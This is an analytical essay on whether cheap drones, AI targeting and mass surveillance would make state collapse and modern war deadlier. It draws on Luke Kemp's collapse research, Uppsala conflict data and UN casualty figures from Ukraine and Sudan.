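# How AI and Mass Surveillance Could Make Large-Scale Conflict and State Collapse More Destructive

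## State collapse, international breakdown and the argument about modern technology

Organised killing often rises after a government collapses or after the arrangements that keep governments from attacking one another break down. Some researchers argue that newer technology would make this killing larger and spread it over a wider area. The technologies they cite are cheap drones, autonomous weapons (weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without a further human decision), AI software that proposes targets to soldiers, and mass surveillance, meaning the routine collection of data on whole populations. Others answer that the same tools help armies aim more carefully, deter attackers or keep fragile states standing. There is little evidence, since few states have collapsed since these tools became common. The two sides also often disagree about what the technology would change.

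*Goliath's Curse* (2025), by Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, is the main recent statement of the view that a modern collapse would be worse than past ones. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them. A state collapses when its officials can no longer enforce rules or raise taxes across the country, although a government may still hold the capital or a seat at the United Nations. Somalia is the usual modern example. Rebel groups overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991, and for many years afterwards nobody governed the whole territory.

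Societal collapse is broader than state collapse and much rarer. Kemp uses the term only when government, economy and population all collapse together, quickly and with lasting effect. The Great Depression was an economic collapse, but most states survived it. Rapa Nui (Easter Island) comes closer to a full modern case. Colonialism and disease devastated the islanders in the nineteenth century, and by 1877 only 111 remained, according to an earlier essay by Kemp in the magazine Aeon.

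The international order, the set of treaties, institutions, alliances and habits that restrain war between states, broke down in the 1930s. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to settle disputes, failed to reverse Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 or Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, and general war followed in 1939. International breakdown and state collapse can cause each other. The First World War brought down the weakened Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, and the collapse of a state can tempt its neighbours to send troops.

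### Why killing follows collapse

When a state collapses, people lose protection first. Police stop coming to work, courts close, garrisons go home, and nobody punishes robbery or murder. In this security vacuum, families turn to whoever has guns, often a militia from their own clan, sect or town. A militia that arms only to defend its own street still looks dangerous to people on the next street, who arm in turn. Scholars of international relations call this spiral a security dilemma when it happens between countries, and it works much the same way between neighbourhoods.

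State collapse also gives rivals something to fight over, because whoever takes the capital usually gains the customs posts, the central bank, any oil revenue and foreign recognition. Under a working government, rival politicians and generals compete for these things through elections, promotions or palace intrigue. After a collapse, nobody enforces the result of such a contest, and a rival who holds back may lose everything. In *The rewards of ruin*, an essay on how ordinary people fared under collapsing empires, Kemp argues that most of the violence comes from a small group trying to build a new power where the old one stood. He cites a study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East, dating from 12,000 to 400 BCE. Fractures and punctures clustered in two periods, when the first states formed and when the Bronze Age empires fell and new states replaced them.

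When a state breaks down, the groups competing for power draw fighters from its old army. War began in Sudan in April 2023 when the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force that the state had built up, began fighting each other. In Iraq, the American occupation dissolved the national army in 2003 and left trained men without jobs. Some former officers later served in ISIS, the jihadist group that seized much of the country.

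When soldiers desert, they also leave their weapons depots behind. After 2011, militias in Libya and rebels as far away as Mali got weapons from Libya's arsenals. The largest stock at risk in modern times was the Soviet Union's. According to Kemp's piece in Aeon, the country had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium when it fell.

Foreign patrons then keep the fighting going. In Syria, Russia and Iran supported the government, while Turkey, several Gulf states and the United States supported various opponents. With a patron's support, a faction that would otherwise have to stop when local taxes ran out can keep fighting after it has ruined the country, and the patron's enemies have a reason to fund the other side.

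Large-scale violence does not require most people to take part. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp said court documents from the Rwandan genocide of 1994 suggest that roughly 3 per cent of the population took part in the violence, over 90 per cent of them men. He also drew on sociological work arguing that mass killing needs a large organisation, an ideology and strong loyalty within small groups. Rwanda does not fit a simple link between collapse and killing, because the organisers controlled a functioning government. The Soviet collapse does not fit one either. Wars broke out in Chechnya, Tajikistan and the Caucasus, but most of the fifteen successor states took over working ministries and police forces and saw little fighting. The danger seems to depend less on the end of a government than on how many armed organisations survive it and whether anyone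 can restrain them.

### The case that past collapses were mild

Kemp argues that past collapses were regional and often left ordinary people better off, but that a collapse today would be global and disastrous.

For the first half, Kemp built a dataset called Mortality of States, or MOROS. It records a best estimate of when each state began and ended, and the reasons scholars have proposed for its ending. It started with about 440 states, he told The Great Simplification, and the version in his book covers more than 300 over five thousand years. The average state lasted 326 years, while empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 on average. Lifespans ranged from four years for China's Later Han dynasty to over a thousand for the Byzantine Empire. A statistical study that Martin Scheffer led with the same data found that a state's risk of ending rises for about its first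 200 years and then stays high.

MOROS is decent evidence that no state is permanent and that great size does not protect one. But an ending in the dataset can be a conquest or a change of regime, and Kemp says that only a small subset of the cases were collapses. The lifespans also don't show how many people died when the states ended.

Kemp uses skeletons as evidence, since taller ones generally mean better-fed and healthier people, while cavities and bone lesions suggest poorer health. He reports that people on the Italian peninsula had been growing taller before Rome's rise, but that this growth slowed dramatically under the empire, leaving them eight centimetres shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. After the western empire fell, skeletons across continental Europe became taller, with fewer cavities and lesions. He sees a similar pattern at the end of the Bronze Age. In Mycenaean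 Greece, kings stood about six centimetres taller than peasants, and once the region's empires fell, men across the eastern Mediterranean began to grow taller.

He gives several reasons. States collected taxes in grain, so people who were no longer taxed had more to eat and could keep more animals. People also left crowded towns, where disease spread. Most old states were extremely unequal. A review of 28 premodern societies found that inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person owns everything beyond what the rest need to survive. Finally, when a population falls, labour becomes scarce and the remaining workers can bargain for more. This survivor effect also raised wages and heights after the Black Death, so such gains don't show that a collapse was mild.

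The survivor effect is the main weakness of the skeletal evidence. People buried a century after the fall were descended from those who survived it, so their height reflects later living conditions and doesn't measure the harm done by the collapse itself. Disease is another complication. If crowding and long-distance trade made Romans short by spreading infection, they could have eaten better than their descendants and still grown less, and their short bones would be poor evidence of an extractive state. Burial customs may also bias the sample, since wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, which removes some of the best-fed people from the count.

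Direct estimates of deaths are no firmer. The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to around 30,000, and archaeological work suggests that Babylonia lost up to 75 per cent of its population at the end of the Bronze Age. Kemp thinks such figures exaggerate deaths, because the usual methods (dated artefacts, genetic diversity, old censuses) cannot easily distinguish people who died from people who left. He cites the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. A much-quoted toll of 36 million rested on data from the writer Matthew White, who later cut his own estimate to 13 million because of problems with the census records. Modern wars support Kemp's point about people leaving. Syria's civil war may have killed about 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, or some twenty people displaced for every death.

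Kemp fairly complains that historians see the past through the eyes of the richest 1 per cent, who left palaces and laments, while farmers left almost nothing. But that also makes it hard for archaeologists to find evidence of farmers who starved, and an average height across a continent can hide a province that did terribly. Kemp accepts that experiences differed sharply. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have watched towns, coinage and Latin vanish within her lifetime, while a peasant in Spain might hardly have noticed the change.

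### Somalia and Iraq

Recent collapses are better documented, and Kemp relies on the example of Somalia. According to his book, a decade after its 1991 collapse, deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Most development indicators also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, which had kept their governments, so the gains are harder to attribute to medicine or aid that reached the whole region. *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp by the journalist Henry Wismayer, repeats the figures and adds that there are "endless caveats".

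The Somali comparison has at least two weaknesses. It sets the Barre years against the situation a decade later, which leaves out the intervening years, including the civil war and famine of the early 1990s. Somalia's state also collapsed while the rest of the world kept working, so Somalis abroad could send money home, traders could import goods and aid agencies could fly in supplies. Kemp reports that school enrolment and adult literacy were the indicators that got worse, and he blames Western donors for withdrawing their money from education, which hints at how much outside support mattered. If Somalia's neighbours and donors had collapsed at the same time, its people would have lost this outside support too.

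In the Aeon essay, Kemp counts 100,000 deaths in Iraq in the first year and a half after the 2003 invasion, followed by the rise of ISIS, and notes that the power vacuum in Libya after 2011 led to the re-emergence of the slave trade. Some of the Iraqi deaths were due to the foreign armies and the insurgency against them rather than the collapse of the state. Even so, Iraq and Somalia went in different directions after losing harsh dictatorships. Kemp explains such differences with what he calls the Somalia–Denmark rule, which holds that the more a state helps its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be. The rule is sensible, but it does not fully explain this contrast, because the two countries also differed in wealth, weapons and the number of outsiders willing to fight there.

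### Do states suppress violence?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the civil war of the 1640s, argued that people without a ruler live in a war of all against all and accept a sovereign in return for safety. On this view, state collapse is deadly almost by definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a statistical case for it in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), estimating that about 15 per cent of people in prehistoric societies died violently.

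Kemp rejects the estimate, and the evidence on the Palaeolithic supports him. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson checked Pinker's list of 21 archaeological sites and found three duplicates, three sites with a single violent death each and one with no war deaths at all. Only one of the rest dated to the Stone Age. Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli examined almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites older than 10,000 BCE. Only six sites had possible signs of violence, and the signs were undisputed at only one, Jebel Sahaba in Sudan. Another systematic study estimated that 1.3 per cent of deaths were violent, compared with about 0.9 per cent of deaths worldwide today from homicide and war. Skeletal counts underestimate violence because wounds that miss bone leave no mark, but they would have to miss a great many violent deaths for the true figure to be 15 per cent.

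It is less clear how far this applies to collapse. By Kemp's figures, the combined population of Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia in the late Palaeolithic was about half a million, scattered in small bands with little to steal, and anyone under threat could walk away. Residents of Baghdad in 2003 lived in a city of millions, amid abandoned arms depots, with several organisations competing to rule them. Even if people are peaceful where no state has ever existed, they can still die in large numbers when rivals fight over who will run the next state. Kemp more or less says this when he describes the violence of imperial collapse as the violence of imperial creation. That is a good answer to Hobbes on human nature, but it doesn't mean that fewer people die when states collapse.

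He also argues from research on earthquakes, hurricanes, bombings and terrorist attacks, which finds that people in a crisis mostly help one another and that mass panic is rare. The finding is solid, and it explains why so few people join in the killing. But a cooperative majority without weapons can do little against a few thousand armed men. Technology that lets a small group do what once took a large one removes part of the protection that most people's reluctance to kill has provided.

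### Why a modern collapse might be worse

In a Guardian interview with Damian Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Kemp gave three reasons to expect worse from now on.

Kemp gives three reasons why state collapse could be more destructive now than in the past. First, violence surges during a collapse as elites try to reassert control, and elites who once had swords and muskets now have nuclear weapons, of which about 10,000 exist. Second, people could once go back to farming or foraging, but specialised modern populations rely on global infrastructure for food and water. Third, the shocks could be larger. Past climate changes that helped to bring down states usually involved about one degree Celsius across a region, whereas the change could now reach three degrees across the planet. Kemp adds engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and "killer robots", his term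 for autonomous weapons. In Aeon he also argues that tightly connected systems fail together, citing a 2010 mathematical study of networks and the interlinked kingdoms of the late Bronze Age.

The argument about weapons is the one that history can test most directly. The Soviet Union collapsed with the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and nobody fired any of it. This shows that a nuclear-armed state can collapse safely, but not that the next one will, because it is a single case in which successor governments cooperated and the United States spent heavily on securing warheads. Links between countries also have mixed effects. They spread shocks, but they also carry grain, loans and refugees, as they did for Somalia. Kemp's pessimism depends on those links failing, so it applies much better to a breakdown of the whole international order than to the collapse of one state within a working order.

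Kemp's account of surveillance describes a different possible future, in which states avoid collapse. He argues that early states grew where rulers could seize stored grain, monopolise good weapons and govern people who could not easily leave. Wismayer gives the modern counterparts as data to seize, autonomous drones and nuclear warheads to monopolise, and digital monitoring to keep people from leaving. Kemp calls the possible result a "Silicon Goliath", a state or group of elites that uses AI to understand and control everyone under it. On The Great Simplification he remarked that ancient rulers knew almost nothing about individual subjects, whereas a state or a large technology company today may know a person's name, income, searches and politics. The same tools might make states last longer but also make their collapse bloodier, if whoever seizes the capital also gets the surveillance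 records. Kemp does not estimate how likely either result is, and his book covers why states fall in much more detail than how many people particular weapons would kill afterwards.

### Counting the deaths

A claim that technology makes conflict more destructive can mean several different things, and a short piece of arithmetic keeps them apart. Direct deaths are people killed by weapons or other violence. Indirect deaths are people who die because war destroyed food supply, health care, water, power or shelter. Then:

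Yearly deaths = number of conflicts × direct deaths per conflict × (1 + indirect deaths per direct death)

Direct deaths per conflict = people within reach × share attacked × chance of dying if attacked

The second line resembles a scheme that Kemp takes from disaster research, in which risk depends on the threat, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. A tsunami, for example, harms only people who live in its path, have no strong shelter and cannot get away.

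Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has ten conflicts in a year. In each, fighters can reach a million people, attack 1 per cent of them (10,000) and kill a fifth of those (2,000). If three more people die of hunger, disease or lost services for each direct death, each conflict kills 8,000 people and the ten together kill 80,000. The table changes one factor at a time from this starting point, except where two plausibly change together.

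| What changes | Factor it moves | Yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 80,000 |
| Cheap drones double the area fighters can strike, and attacks double too | People within reach, 1 million to 2 million | 160,000 |
| The same drones, but fighters have no more munitions than before | Reach doubles, share attacked halves | 80,000 |
| AI targeting or autonomous weapons allow more attacks with the same soldiers | Share attacked, 1% to 1.5% | 120,000 |
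| Population records help killers find chosen victims | Share attacked falls to 0.5%, chance of dying rises from 20% to 60% | 120,000 |
| Strikes on power, water and grain stores | Indirect deaths per direct death, 3 to 5 | 120,000 |
| Weapons and fighters spread and start new wars | Number of conflicts, 10 to 12 | 96,000 |
| Surveillance and strong defences deter some wars | Number of conflicts, 10 to 8 | 64,000 |
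| Interceptors, warnings and shelters | Chance of dying, 20% to 10% | 40,000 |

The two drone rows differ only in supply. Longer reach adds deaths when fighters have spare munitions or when new targets are softer than the old ones. Otherwise it moves the same number of deaths to different places. Similarly, using records to select targets raises deaths only if the share of people attacked is large enough. If selection had cut that share to 0.2 per cent, with the same 60 per cent chance of dying, direct deaths would have fallen from 2,000 to 1,200 per conflict. Targeted violence can therefore kill fewer people than indiscriminate violence, or more if the list of targets is long. Increases in several factors multiply, so raising each of the three direct factors by 50 per cent would raise direct deaths to a little more than three times their original level.

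Averages also mislead here because the sizes of wars are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme wars account for much of the total deaths. If nine of the ten invented conflicts killed 8,000 people each and the tenth escalated and killed 800,000, the yearly toll would be 872,000, and an analyst who studied only the nine would miss over 90% of the deaths. A technology could reduce deaths in most wars and still raise the expected total by making one enormous war slightly more likely.

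### The situation in 2025

The most widely used count of direct deaths comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University, whose records of armed conflict go back to 1946. In 2025 it recorded 65 conflicts with a state on at least one side, the most on record. Thirteen of these were wars, the most since 1992. UCDP classifies a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year.

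Eight of the conflicts were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. They included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, and the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria. Shawn Davies, a senior analyst at the programme, links the rise to international tension and changes in the global security order. The number is still small, and border clashes are counted along with full invasions, so the rise is better evidence of weakening restraint than of a general breakdown like the 1930s.

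Uppsala counted around 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, the second-highest total since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Conflicts between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013. One-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or organised group, killed about 76,500. That was more than five times the 2024 figure and the most since 1994, mainly because of the massacres after a paramilitary alliance took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The remaining 153,600 or so were battle-related deaths in conflicts involving states.

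The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for at least 94,700 of those battle deaths, or about 62 per cent. The other 64 conflicts averaged around 900 each. The war in Ukraine and the killing in Sudan involve both sorts of breakdown, because Russia, a great power, invaded its neighbour and Sudan's armed forces split.

Siri Aas Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), a companion survey from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same Uppsala data. It also finds 65 conflicts, in 35 countries, and eight between states, but gives more than 255,000 fatalities. Its abstract lists the one-sided killing in Sudan among the causes of a high number of "battle-related deaths". Uppsala counts one-sided killing separately from battle-related deaths, so summaries that repeat this wording mix the two categories. The Uppsala figures are therefore safer to use, but they cover only direct deaths. The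 244,600 excludes people who starved or died for lack of a hospital because of these wars.

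## How cheap drones extend killing behind the front line

A militia with rifles and mortars can kill people within a few kilometres of its positions. With cheap drones, the same fighters can hit a particular car 30 kilometres away or a power station hundreds of kilometres away. The number of additional deaths depends partly on whether people within reach can hide or leave. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine and Sudan, where both sides in each war now use drones in large numbers.

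### Types of drone

Short-range piloted drones are small, battery-powered aircraft, usually with four rotors. In Ukraine most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), which verifies civilian deaths and injuries there, described them in *Deadly Drones* (2025). Most carry a grenade, a mortar shell or a small mine. They can fly faster than 100 kilometres an hour, their batteries last around an hour, and they work up to about 30 kilometres from the pilot. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine bought thousands in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and by 2025 its factories could make 4.5 million.

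One-way attack drones look like small aeroplanes. They usually fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates, often hundreds of kilometres away, and explode on arrival. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms. Russia now builds its own version. The American equivalent is the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which the United States first used in combat in its war with Iran in 2026.

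Armed fixed-wing drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the American Reaper, can circle for many hours while a crew on the ground watches through their cameras and fires guided bombs or missiles. The crew then lands them on a runway so they can be used again. These drones cost millions of dollars and need an airfield, spare parts and trained crews, so few militias could keep them flying without foreign backing. Sudan's army has received drone technology from Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey, according to *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) by ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a research group that compiles reports of political violence. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have received drones from the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them.

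### An attack from launch to impact

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine documented many FPV drone attacks on cars around Kherson, a Ukrainian city where the Dnipro river forms the front line. A pilot and perhaps one or two helpers fix a munition to the drone and launch it from cover on the far bank. At 100 kilometres an hour, it reaches a village 15 kilometres away in nine minutes, with most of its battery left for searching. The monitors reviewed more than 100 videos of such flights that Russian channels had posted. The pilots scanned large areas before closing in on moving cars, which were plainly visible on the screen, and some seemed to pick the first moving vehicle they came across. They followed the car and then dropped a munition on it or dived the drone into it. Other pilots followed buses along their regular routes and dropped munitions through the ventilation hatch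 in the roof.

A pilot whose drone carries several munitions can attack the same person again. A man in Kharkiv region told the monitors that he pretended to be dead so that the drone hovering over him would not drop another munition. A 68-year-old man near Kherson noticed a drone following his car and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, but the pilot dropped a shell on him.

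An artillery crew usually fires at a map reference, whereas an FPV pilot can see who is about to die. In principle that should protect civilians, and armies often defend drones on this ground. HRMMU concluded that in Ukraine it had not. Men made up about two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones, while in Kherson region their share for other weapons was 50 to 55 per cent. The monitors suspect that pilots assume that men are soldiers. In one case Russian channels posted video of the killing of a 71-year-old man, a nurse's husband, and described him as a Ukrainian soldier. A camera makes it possible to spare civilians, but the result depends on the pilot's orders and on whether anyone punishes a pilot who ignores the law. (Drones that choose their own targets, with no pilot watching, raise further problems.)

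### Cost

An opinion article in Fair Observer says a LUCAS drone costs about $35,000 and a Tomahawk cruise missile more than $2.5 million, a ratio of roughly 70 to 1. The ratio is correct per weapon, but an attacker is paying to get explosive onto a target, and the two weapons deliver very different amounts.

A LUCAS drone carries about 18 kilograms of payload and a Tomahawk missile about 450. The Tomahawk costs about 70 times as much per weapon but only about 3 times as much per kilogram launched, at around $5,600 compared with around $1,900 for the drone.

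Interception further reduces drones' cost advantage over missiles. On one night in June 2026 Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles at Ukraine, according to Ukrainian air force figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). Thirty-three of each hit their targets, or 5 per cent of the drones and 45 per cent of the missiles. If American weapons hit at the same rates, each drone hit would cost about $700,000 and each missile hit about $5.5 million, roughly eight times as much. Per kilogram of explosive delivered, the missile would be cheaper, at about $12,000 against $39,000.

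The comparison makes the drones look worse than they should, because 30 of the 33 missiles that got through were ballistic missiles, which are much faster and harder to stop than a Tomahawk. Russia also launches unarmed decoys with its attack drones, so the 5 per cent figure is probably too low for armed drones. But the calculation still shows why launch price alone is a poor basis for comparing drones with missiles.

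A drone's low price matters more against soft targets. Eighteen kilograms of explosive is enough for a market, a fuel tanker or an electrical transformer, and most of a Tomahawk's warhead would be wasted on them. A Patriot interceptor missile costs several million dollars, so a country that fires one at a $35,000 drone spends far more than the drone cost even when it succeeds, and has one fewer for the next ballistic missile. Nobody would sell a Tomahawk to most armed groups, so their realistic alternative to a drone is having no way to strike at that distance.

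### Civilian casualties in Ukraine

UN monitors at HRMMU recorded 1,754 civilian casualties (people killed or injured) from short-range drones in Ukraine in 2024 and 3,865 in 2025, a rise of 120 per cent (*2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022*, 2026). Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the drones added to the harm or replaced older weapons. In the table below, the row for other weapons, which include artillery, aerial bombs and mines, is the total minus the two rows above it.

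| Weapon | Casualties in 2024 (killed) | Casualties in 2025 (killed) | Change in casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 1,754 (226) | 3,865 (577) | +2,111 |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 3,100 (531) | 5,125 (682) | +2,025 |
| All other weapons | 6,372 (1,331) | 5,666 (1,255) | −706 |
| Total | 11,226 (2,088) | 14,656 (2,514) | +3,430 |

Most of the harm from short-range drones in 2025 seems to have been extra. If drones had simply replaced artillery, the fall in harm from artillery (third row) would roughly match the rise in harm from drones (first row), but it was only a third as large for casualties and about a fifth as large for deaths. However, Russia attacked harder along the front in 2025, and without drones it might have fired more shells, so that harm from artillery would have risen. In that case, drones replaced more of that harm than this comparison suggests.

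Civilians hit by short-range drones are no more likely to die than those hit by other weapons. In 2025, about 15 per cent of civilian casualties from these drones died, compared with 18 per cent for other weapons. The increase in civilian casualties came from more attacks over a wider area. Improved technology extended the drones' reach from around 10 kilometres behind the front to around 30, tripling the depth of the area in danger. Ukraine alone bought 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, and Russia used them on a similar scale. At most, there was about one civilian casualty for every thousand drones. Most pilots were evidently aiming at soldiers, and many drones hit nothing, but with so many drones, even rare decisions to attack civilians add up to thousands of victims.

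In the first half of 2026, short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured a year earlier, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). In June they killed 89 people and injured 588, while artillery and rockets killed 27 and injured 171, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) from the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reported that short-range drones killed 111 people and injured 710 in July, their highest monthly figures in the whole war.

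In October, the most recent month with verified figures, all weapons killed at least 372 civilians and injured 1,981. Short-range drones caused 19 per cent of those casualties, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). That is about 450 people, a little over half the July number. Autumn fog, better defences and departures from front-line villages could each explain part of the decline. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused 18 per cent, and long-range missiles and drones caused more than half. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported on 3 December that the mission's total for January to October was 2,957 killed and 17,218 injured, up 63 per cent on 2025.

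Russian authorities also reported that Ukrainian attacks killed 250 civilians in Russia and injured 1,596 in the first half of 2026, more than double the casualties of a year earlier. UN monitors cannot verify these figures.

### Civilian deaths in Sudan

Drones account for a larger share of the killing in Sudan. They caused more than 80 per cent of the civilian deaths that the UN recorded there in the first four months of 2026, killing at least 880 people, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). A press release on allAfrica, *Sudan* (2026), gives the UN's figures to the end of October as at least 2,230 civilians killed, more than 1,630 of them by drones. The drones' share was lower from July to October, at 62 per cent, or close to 520 of 840 deaths.

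Recorded civilian deaths in Sudan fell even as drones' share of them rose to 80 per cent. OHCHR documented 3,384 civilian deaths in the first half of 2025 (*Human Rights Situation in the Sudan*) and 1,390 in the first half of 2026. Excluding executions and other unlawful killings away from the fighting, the number fell from 2,394 to 1,254, the latter figure reported by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026). The early months of 2025 included the battle for the capital, Khartoum, and a major RSF offensive in North Darfur. In a single air strike that March, the army killed at least 350 people at a market in the village of Tora. Drones' share of deaths rose partly because other kinds of killing declined.

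Attacks on markets are the best evidence that drones are replacing other weapons. OHCHR documented at least 38 market attacks by all weapons in the first half of 2025, and at least 39 by drones alone in the first half of 2026. Fighters seem to have kept attacking markets about as often but switched to drones.

ACLED, which counts soldiers and civilians together, recorded 515 drone strikes in 2025 that killed at least 2,670 people. Deaths rose nearly 600 per cent from 2024, while strikes rose 81 per cent. These figures imply around 285 strikes and somewhat under 400 deaths in 2024, so the average number of people killed per strike rose from between one and two to about five. Heavier drones, more attacks on crowds, or fuller reporting of the deadliest strikes could explain the change.

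Drones were the leading cause of civilian death in Sudan in 2026 but a minor one in 2025, a far deadlier year. ACLED put the number of civilians killed by air and drone strikes in 2025 at 1,032, according to The Independent's *Officials warn Sudan conflict has been ‘abandoned’ as war enters fourth year* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the UN had documented at least 11,300 civilian deaths from all causes of violence that year, including those in the massacres at El Fasher. The two organisations use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that air and drone strikes together caused about a tenth of civilian killings in 2025.

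All of these numbers are too low, and some kinds of death are missed more often than others. OHCHR's staff in Sudan lose contact with sources when the internet is down, and often can't tell dead civilians from dead fighters. People who know of summary executions stay silent for fear of revenge. Survivors of a drone strike on a market have less reason to fear whoever controls the town, since the attacker is usually on the other side. If drone deaths are therefore more likely to be recorded than other deaths, their true share of the total is lower than the recorded share, by an unknown amount.

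Even the fullest count would cover only civilians. Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes its military losses by weapon, so there is no good statistical evidence on whether drones have increased battlefield deaths or only changed how soldiers die.

Drones have caused some harm that older weapons could not have. In just over two weeks from 20 October 2026, the UN recorded 29 drone strikes, which it attributed to the RSF, on electricity facilities and fuel stations across 11 Sudanese states. The blackouts and fuel shortages affected millions of people far from the fighting. Drones also let both sides keep attacking through the rainy season, when mud used to stop ground offensives for months. The RSF has almost no bombers, and its artillery could not have reached most of the 11 states. The case that drones cause additional deaths is therefore much stronger far behind the front line than near it,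 where mortars and shells would have fallen anyway.

### Lethality and dispersion

History gives some reason to doubt that deadlier weapons lead to more deaths. Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer who became a military historian, made this case in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). He scored weapons from swords to nuclear bombs on a "theoretical lethality index", which estimates how many people a weapon could disable in an hour if the enemy stood packed together in front of it. The score multiplies the weapon's rate of fire, the number of people each shot can hit, the chance that a hit disables them, and factors for range, accuracy and reliability. A sword scores 23, an eighteenth-century musket 43, a 1903 magazine rifle 495, and a French field gun of the First World War nearly 390,000.

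Armies responded by spreading out. Dupuy estimates that 100,000 soldiers took up about one square kilometre in antiquity, 20 in the Napoleonic Wars, about 250 in the First World War and about 2,750 in the Second. To estimate a weapon's practical effect, he divided its score by a dispersion factor. The 1903 rifle's score of 495, divided by 250, falls to about 2, less than a tenth of the sword's score against ancient armies standing shoulder to shoulder. Artillery's score grew faster than armies spread out, but an army has far fewer guns than rifles. Daily losses fell over the same centuries. Seventeenth-century armies commonly lost 15 per cent or more of their men in a day of battle, while a division in the Second World War typically lost a few per cent or less.

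Dupuy's finding covers only soldiers' daily losses. Battles that had once ended by nightfall came to last for months. A force that loses 2 per cent of its remaining strength each day loses 45 per cent of it in a month, and the twentieth century's long campaigns killed more soldiers than earlier wars despite their lower daily rates. Still, the fall in daily rates is a good reason not to predict deaths from a weapon's performance on a test range, because people adapt to new weapons and will adapt to drones.

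Spreading out protects soldiers less against drones than against shells. Suppose a shell disables everyone within an area of 500 square metres and lands at random among the troops. At Napoleonic density, one man to every 200 square metres, it would hit two or three. At Second World War density, one man to every 27,500 square metres, only one shell in 55 would hit anybody. An FPV drone pilot looks for a person and flies the drone to them, so spreading out only makes the search longer. At a few hundred dollars each, drones are worth using on a single soldier. Soldiers have to hide instead, by digging in, moving in twos and threes, and waiting for darkness or bad weather.

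Civilians can copy some of the ways soldiers hide from drones. Residents near the front in Ukraine told monitors that they listened for drones whenever they were outdoors, stopped driving, or travelled in fog. But they still have to buy food and see doctors. Wells, hospitals and bus stops are in fixed places, and a market cannot spread out enough to be safe and still work as a market. Soldiers also get rations, medics and trained officers who organise their hiding, while villagers in many places lost their bus service because drivers would not take the risk.

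Leaving is the most effective thing civilians can do, and the ages of the victims suggest that it works well. Children made up less than 2 per cent of the casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025, probably in part because Ukraine orders families with children to evacuate front-line communities. People aged 60 and over, who often lack the money, health or will to move, made up more than 45 per cent of civilians killed in front-line areas in 2025, though they are a quarter of the population. Danielle Bell, who heads HRMMU, said that drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable". Deaths in such places can fall because hardly anyone still lives there.

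Leaving also depends on having somewhere safer to go. Ukrainians who move from Kherson to Kyiv are much safer there, but they escape only the FPV drones, not the Shaheds. In Sudan, civilians began returning to Khartoum in early 2026, after the army recaptured it, but then a new wave of drone attacks reached the capital and its airport.

### Counter-drone defences

The simplest defence against a radio-controlled drone is a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the pilot's signal. Jammers became widespread on both sides of the front in Ukraine during 2023. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. By July 2026 Bell was telling reporters that jamming was less and less effective as these drones spread, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Ante el aumento de ataques contra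 civiles, Ucrania crea una policía "antidrones"* (2026). The jammers' advantage had lasted perhaps one or two years before it began to shrink. Fibre-optic drones are heavier because of the spool, and the cable can snag or break. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, said that drone technology was changing "every week" on both sides, as reported in JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine humanitarian* (2026).

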